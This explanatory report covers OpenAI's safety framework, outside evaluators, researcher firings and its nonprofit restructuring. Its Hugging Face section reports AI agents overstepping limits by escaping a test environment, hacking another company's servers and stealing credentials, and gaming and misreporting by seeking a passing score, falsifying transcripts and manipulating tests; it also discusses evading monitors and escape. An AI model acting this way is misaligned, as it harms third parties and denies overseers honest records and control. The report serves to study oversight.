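Some of the changes made the rules clearer. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model was "high" if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and "critical" if it could open new routes. Dropping the lower levels made little difference, since they had never stopped a release. The new rules also led OpenAI to treat its ChatGPT agent as "high" for biology in July 2025 and add safeguards, although it had no definite proof that the agent could help a novice make a weapon.

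Other changes weakened the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with the removal of persuasion, which had covered mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said it would deal with those by investigating misuse and through its terms of use, which forbid political campaigning with its tools. That is a reasonable way to handle propaganda, which rarely causes mass deaths, but persuasion was the area in which GPT-4o had scored highest. Adler pointed out that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests on versions of a model specially trained to bring out dangerous abilities, a change it had left out of its own list. Without those tests, testers may underestimate what a determined attacker could get from a model.

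The clause about rivals caused the most concern. OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

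The case for the clause is strongest when the risk is misuse. If a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival. OpenAI would then prevent little by holding back a similar model, and might lose customers to the less careful company. It is also better for a company to announce that it is relaxing a rule than to break it quietly. Anthropic had added a similar provision to its safety policy in October 2024.

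The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from the AI system itself. If a self-improving model might escape its developer's control, releasing a second one adds to the risk. For example, if each model independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing both would raise the risk from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. OpenAI's third condition ought to rule out an adjustment in such a case, but the company applied the same clause to every risk in the framework.

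Critics also feared the effect on competition. OpenAI had pledged in its Charter to stop racing a careful rival, but the new clause could give it a reason to lower its own requirements if a rival was careless. A developer that expected this would have less reason to be careful, since OpenAI would no longer match its caution. The effect depends largely on how strictly OpenAI interprets the clause's four conditions. Unless the board's Safety and Security Committee objected, OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, at a time when it was losing customers to a competitor.

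## Outside evaluators, the Hugging Face incident and the 2026 firings

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, ran most of the tests under it and interpreted the results. Outsiders could check the company's judgement only if it gave them access to its models. It gave some evaluators access from GPT-4 onwards, and in November 2026 it agreed to let evaluators work inside its offices for months. By then OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's servers. OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, one of whom said he was fired over how he communicated with an outside evaluator.

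### How outside evaluation works

An evaluator such as the nonprofit METR usually gets temporary access to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. It gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and scores the results. It shows the developer a draft before publishing its findings, sometimes in the developer's system card.

What an evaluator can find depends on its access. If it can only type questions and read answers, it sees little more than a customer does. If it can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, it may catch the model planning to cheat. Training data and monitoring records can help show why a model misbehaved and whether the company noticed. Evaluators also need time to try different instructions and tools. A model rarely shows everything it can do on the first attempt, so a hurried test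 may underestimate its abilities.

Evaluators promise to keep the company's secrets in return for access. The company reads the report before publication and may ask for redactions, or for a delay so that it can fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Both requests can be reasonable, but a company could also use them to hide something embarrassing. Readers can't tell the difference unless the evaluator is free to describe what is missing. An evaluator that complains too much may not be invited back, and Beth Barnes of METR mentioned this pressure in 2024.

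### From GPT-4 to the complaints of 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The group could not retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had access to the final version.

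Some of the outside work on GPT-4o came too late to affect the launch, which OpenAI's safety staff had rushed to prepare for. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the version that produced only text. Their results could still inform later releases.

In April 2025 METR publicly complained about how little time it had to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It had tested them more hurriedly than earlier models such as o1, and thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores. It still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. METR warned that testing a model's abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in a digest of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

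OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes as outside testers. It said these testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. That partly answers the complaint that testers often saw an older version than the public did, but not METR's complaint about testing time.

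OpenAI arranged a wider range of outside assessments for GPT-5, released that August. They tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. In early 2026, METR began to review whole companies rather than single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought and private information about how it used and monitored AI. Each company approved what METR could disclose from that private information.

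### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had left a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. After the first problematic behaviour, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

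OpenAI asked METR to assess "the model behavior observed during the incident". Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own report the same day.

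Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have wanted information about how the automated scoring worked more than the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

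The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. The agents appeared to be trying to fool the scoring system, not people. The finding still matters for human oversight because OpenAI and outside investigators rely on the same kind of records.

### What METR could conclude about OpenAI's oversight

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though the investigators described their work as focusing "mostly" on that week. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not judge whether managers had missed earlier warnings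 or responded well. They did not reach an overall verdict on OpenAI's oversight because the company had not asked for one.

Some of their findings still reflect badly on OpenAI's controls. The company failed to keep its agents apart, and the agents communicated for days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argued that the guardrails in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI already had a way to spot the attack and wasn't using it effectively in its own research. The company planned to tighten the security of its research systems, monitor agents' chains of thought more widely and centralise its incident response. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

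The investigators took no payment. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They wrote that, apart from the redactions they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented on a draft. OpenAI had given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Six days was very short for an event of this size, but few companies would have let outsiders in while their own investigation was still under way.

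The incident strengthened the case for examining models earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

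Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support the argument. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage under July 9. OpenAI had started the hacking tests the day before, using that model and an unreleased internal one. However thoroughly Apollo examined GPT-5.6 Sol, it would learn nothing about the internal model or about how hundreds of agents would behave together.

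METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the nonprofit "ultimately must answer" for how the company handled this one, including how quickly it resumed work on the same models.

### A promise of employee-like access

After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. He called this "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can look up documents, read colleagues' discussions and ask people questions without negotiating each request, which outside evaluators had never been able to do at OpenAI.

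Ten days later the company published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explained that assessors would examine OpenAI's "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. They would check whether the evidence supported an argument, whether staff had kept to the argument's conditions and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI wanted them to "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. It also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

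### Two accounts of the firings

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports suggested that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied the next morning.

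OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems' behaviour. According to the letter, he had taken care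 to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the firings had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

Both sides could be telling the truth about the basic facts. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still told it something he was not allowed to share. Balesni may have removed what he considered sensitive and left in something his managers thought was secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner had given a similar account of his dismissal in 2024. The dispute is about how clear the rules were and whether OpenAI would have treated the same disclosure as harshly if it had gone to an ordinary business partner.

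OpenAI has not published its investigation. It has not publicly identified the information or policies involved, or all the recipients. It also has not said whether managers had approved any of the contacts or whether the disclosures caused harm. It gave a single reason for all three firings, although Korbak and Balesni described different work, and ABC News reported no separate explanation for Wang's. OpenAI may have had good reasons to be brief, since the details might reveal the secrets it wanted to protect or expose it to a lawsuit. But without those details, outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the firings were a proportionate response to a serious breach or a punishment for helping evaluators too freely.

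OpenAI formally forbids retaliation against employees who use its channels for raising concerns, and it recognises their right to report to government agencies. But METR is a private nonprofit, so information that an employee gives it does not clearly have the same protection as a report to a regulator.

Even if OpenAI was right to fire him, the firing can make his colleagues less open with evaluators. An employee who knows only that OpenAI fired a colleague over his communication with METR has to guess what he did wrong. The safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible, even about things the company would have been happy to share.

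### The agreements with four assessors

On November 16, six weeks after news of the firings, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has an agreed subject, and OpenAI supplies at least one of them, Transluce, with computing power, equipment and a place to work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
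| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of the monitors, is planned |
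| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; a fuller study is planned for 2027 |

This is much more than evaluators had in 2025. METR can search training records as well as the finished model for problems that OpenAI's own tests missed. Apollo will check whether models tried to undermine controls during internal use, which is close to what went wrong in July. The assessors are also credible. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on research showing that OpenAI's models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to want over users' instructions, and OpenAI allowed at least some unflattering findings to become public.

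The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to wait before publishing. Apollo described its terms in a post on X, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence that supports a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work an essential part of the deal.

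Transluce published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment for the work. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's directors had depended largely on Altman for information about safety.

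Under the same agreement, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident was one of these, and Wijk and colleagues could at least describe how it behaved. If Transluce found a similar problem, the public might not learn of it, even though the committee would.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an independent check. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it could do that without being an independent assessor.

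### Whether evaluators can hear from staff

The firings made it look dangerous for employees to talk to evaluators. The November agreements address this by setting rules for those conversations. OpenAI approves a list of staff who may talk to Apollo. NPR reported that if someone not on the list approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

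This is probably an improvement for people on the list, because a written arrangement makes it harder for OpenAI to claim later that they should not have talked to an evaluator. If Korbak had worked under one, he might have known what he could say, and outsiders might have had a clearer standard for judging his dismissal.

Employees who are not on the list gain much less. Suppose an engineer believes that a monitor failed and that her manager ignored it. If she approaches Apollo's technical experts, who work in the same building, OpenAI will learn of the conversation before she can explain the problem. She could use OpenAI's anonymous hotline, but the people who handle reports work for OpenAI. She could go to a government agency, if one was interested and understood the subject.

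Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Sutskever's unchecked memo about Altman shows why evaluators should verify what staff tell them. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about its own failures. Apollo's main protection is that it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

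Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She thought such interviews were important because staff "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what worried employees without exposing any one of them as the source.

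OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation, and that it expected to deepen the relationships and share what it learned. That is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it does not justify Altman's description of the access, which Transluce itself said was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

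The published scopes do not include an investigation of the October firings or a full review of how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could commission either without giving assessors permanent access to everything. An independent reviewer could read the messages that led to the firings, compare them with the policies OpenAI cited and publish a finding without revealing confidential information.

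## The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit control

The Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. It can hold back OpenAI's models because the nonprofit controls the company that builds them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended that control. Former employees, law professors and charities opposed it, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with the company for much of 2025. The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 kept some of the nonprofit's powers and removed the limits on investors' returns.

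### What nonprofit control gave the public

OpenAI's directors had to serve the nonprofit's charitable purpose rather than "the private gain of any person". The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation defined that purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company, so the same duty covered the business. If the directors thought a profitable model was dangerous, they could refuse to release it, whatever that cost investors.

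Because humanity cannot go to court itself, state officials act on its behalf. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, as OpenAI does. Either attorney general could sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting the mission.

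The public also had a financial claim, through the nonprofit's right to all returns above investors' caps.

Altman cited these protections when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, saying that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. He also said AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to them.

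### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff to run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Major companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares.

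OpenAI promised that the restructuring would make the nonprofit one of the best resourced in history. It also complained that the existing structure, which was meant to put the mission ahead of investors' interests, did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

OpenAI acknowledged in a court filing that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to withdraw if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Some could cancel their funding commitments, and others could take their money back with interest.

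In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get shares worth about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The next month a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. Musk owned a competitor and was already suing OpenAI, so the bid may have been tactical, but it made $30 billion look like a low price for the nonprofit's shares and its control of OpenAI combined.

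Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, criticised the plan within a day. Brundage saw "red flags" and worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

### The legal argument against it

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group, which included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Rosie Campbell and Richard Ngo. They told the court from firsthand experience that OpenAI's leaders had treated nonprofit control as central to the company's strategy and had used it to recruit staff.

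Later that month a broader group sent the two attorneys general an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), which was also the group's name. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, organised the effort with lawyers and advocates from other organisations. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. Among the signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

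Their argument went as follows.

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. Greg Brockman had said as much in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."
2. Directors of a charity with a specific purpose must advance that purpose, and doing good in general is not enough. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that clearly threatens those goals is beyond the charity's legal powers.
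3. For a charity concerned with how AGI turns out, control of a leading AI company is worth more than any sum of money, because no amount could buy the same influence elsewhere.
4. Under the plan, that control would pass to PBC directors who had to weigh profit against the public benefit. Only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong, and shareholders would mostly want more profit.
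5. The nonprofit could not make up for this by spending its new wealth on hospitals and schools, because a charity must use donations for the purpose for which it received them.
6. The directors therefore had no right to give up control, and the attorneys general should stop them.

The signatories asked readers to imagine that a nonprofit founded to make nuclear technology safe had sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

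The argument depends most on the claim that control is worth more than money, which is partly a question of fact. OpenAI could reply that controlling a company that had fallen behind for lack of capital would do little for humanity. The signatories answered that this assumed the world would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors, which they thought was hard to believe given its record on safety testing and exit agreements. OpenAI's legal duty to the public set it apart from competitors, and the plan would remove that duty. If the concern was that an American company should reach AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI could assist another American laboratory, as its Charter allowed for.

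They also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its shares required the nonprofit to lose control. Later events supported this objection. OpenAI raised more than $100 billion with the nonprofit still formally in charge, although the nonprofit's control was by then much weaker.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, though the company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its profit caps. In a letter to the company, quoted by Lawfare, Altman wrote that in 2015 its founders "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would accomplish their mission.

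The attorneys general deserve much of the credit. Delaware's Kathy Jennings started her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser. Her office later wrote that OpenAI had changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's Rob Bonta.

In a follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), the critics said the new proposal might be "a step in the right direction" but wanted more detail. "Control" could mean managing the business, as the nonprofit's board had done, or only appointing the people who managed it.

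Three days after that letter, OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan to Bonta (OpenAI, 2025). They were answering a separate petition against the restructuring, and said the petition's legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". They also wrote that the company was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that collected evidence about the restructuring, Altman's honesty, the company's safety practices and its directors' conflicts of interest. Most of the evidence was already public in news reports, court papers and company documents, but the site was useful because it gathered it in one place while the attorneys general were deciding what to demand.

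Its material on conflicts of interest was directly relevant to those negotiations. OpenAI counted most of its directors as independent because they did not work there or own shares in it, but some had other business ties to the company. For example, the chair, Bret Taylor, had co-founded Sierra, a start-up that builds customer-service agents partly on OpenAI's models. Such a director might have reason to favour OpenAI's commercial success even without owning shares.

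### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the Foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical defences against the risks of AI.

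The Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that an independent panel judged to be AGI.

The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It will receive shares only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years, and it will receive more the higher the price is above that level. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

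In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI generates. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI generated $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old rules, while its new 26 percent share would give it $260 billion. If OpenAI generated $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new ones, before the warrant. It would receive the same amount under either set of rules if OpenAI generated about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI has not published the real total of the caps, so outsiders cannot work out the actual break-even point.

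The Foundation is therefore richer if OpenAI does moderately well and probably much poorer if it does what its founders hoped.

The attorneys general obtained about twenty commitments. These affected safety most:

- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
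- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the PBC's mission.

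OpenAI cannot withdraw from the California agreement on its own, and either side can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. This makes the agreement's commitments much firmer than OpenAI's earlier voluntary ones about computing power and safety testing. But under terms the California Attorney General accepted, the Foundation controls the PBC only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and the Foundation's board may decide to give them up. The state would get notice of such a decision but no automatic veto, so it would have to go to court to stop it.

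The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which its organisers published the following month.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Nonprofit's power over releases | Full | None | Its safety committee can halt them |
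| Directors' priority | The mission | A balance of the mission and other interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Investors' returns | Capped | OpenAI did not mention the caps | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | 26 percent, plus a warrant |
| Microsoft's access to AGI | None | Unknown | Until 2032 |
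| Pledge to stop and assist a careful rival | In the Charter | OpenAI did not mention it | In the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| Attorneys general | Oversee the business through the nonprofit | Oversee only a separate charity | Oversee the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |

### How later fundraising changed the stake

When a company sells new shares, existing owners who buy none end up owning a smaller percentage of it. OpenAI announced in February, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), that it had raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, which made it worth $840 billion afterwards. If the Foundation bought no shares, its stake fell from 26 percent to about 22.6 percent. In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at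 $1.25T valuation*). That sale would have reduced the stake by a fraction of a percentage point, to roughly 22 percent.

These are estimates, and new shares for employees would lower the figure further. But each remaining share was worth much more. At the November valuation, 22 percent is worth about $275 billion, more than twice the stake's value a year earlier.

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to its tax filing. The *New York Times* reported the figures in an article quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It had started 2025 with about $14 million.

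The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still counts as a public charity. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The comparison is harsh for 2025, since the Foundation acquired its shares only in late October and cannot spend them as cash. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation has since announced larger plans, including $1 billion in giving, and appointed the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on AI resilience.

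Zaremba knows the technology well, but his appointment illustrates a conflict of interest that Not For Private Gain had warned about. Some of the most valuable safety research might reveal faults in OpenAI's models, and the Foundation's wealth depends on how well those models sell.

### Real concessions or nominal control?

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgements are reasonable because they compare the outcome with different starting points. The December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with a minority of the shares and no say over safety. The nonprofit now has a legal right to stop a release, and state officials can act if it misuses that right. Compared with the 2019 structure, however, the public lost the cap on returns, the nonprofit's claim to govern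 AGI, and the rule that the mission came first in every decision. When deciding whether to lobby against a safety law, for example, OpenAI's directors can now weigh shareholders' interests against the mission.

Others think even the remaining control is mostly nominal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asking whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation could dismiss the PBC's directors, but its board would mostly have been dismissing its own members. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and agreed that a second director would leave the PBC's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training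 on their separate duties. The training may help conscientious directors notice conflicts, but it can't make them impartial about a company they help run.

Shareholders have gained some power over the board too. A two-thirds vote can remove a PBC director, although shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or two of the seven directors. The Foundation's own votes make this difficult. If it opposed a removal while holding 26 percent of the votes, the owners of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to agree. If it held 22 percent, about 86 percent would. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so the threat to its control is small for now, though directors may still consider it when they expect a decision to upset investors.

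A more serious weakness is that the settlement would not stop employees and Microsoft from reversing another firing of the chief executive, as they did in 2023. The committee's power to halt a release might still be easier to use. Delaying one model for a few months would annoy investors, but it would give employees much less reason to resign than firing a popular chief executive would.

The committee needs good information to use this power well. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. The document that defines the committee's authority, dated September 15, 2024, was still not public. The Foundation may also be less willing to delay because its warrant is worthless unless OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold by a fixed date.

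What happened to the Charter suggests some caution about the other concessions. Delaware's lawyers considered the PBC's use of the Charter's principles a key part of the deal. Those principles include the pledge to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. OpenAI did not write that pledge into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have bound the company. Six months later, OpenAI published new principles that left the pledge out.

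On balance, the critics won a real veto over unsafe releases, but most of the people who hold it also direct the company it is meant to restrain.

### Musk's lawsuit and the verdict of May 2026

Elon Musk wanted a court to go further than the attorneys general had. He had sued OpenAI in California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court that August. His central claim was that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business that enriched private investors. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

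OpenAI answered that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017, under his own control, and was now trying to hold back a competitor to his company xAI. It countersued him in April 2025. It also played down his role as a donor, saying that he gave less than a third of the $137 million it had received in cash donations, which would put his share below $46 million.

Musk was an awkward ally for people who cared about the mission, because he stood to gain if OpenAI did badly. But private citizens can rarely sue to enforce a charity's purpose, and as a wealthy donor, he was one of the few people outside government who could try.

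In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Over about three weeks, jurors heard the evidence about the 2023 firing and Altman's honesty, and arguments over what the founders had promised.

On May 18 the jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, and the judge dismissed the case. American law limits how long people have to sue, usually counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, and a late claim fails even if it is true. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company openly in 2019, five years before Musk sued.

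The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises, and it did not find that the restructuring was lawful or that Musk's account was wrong. OpenAI's win removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public, and the company filed confidential paperwork for a sale three weeks later.

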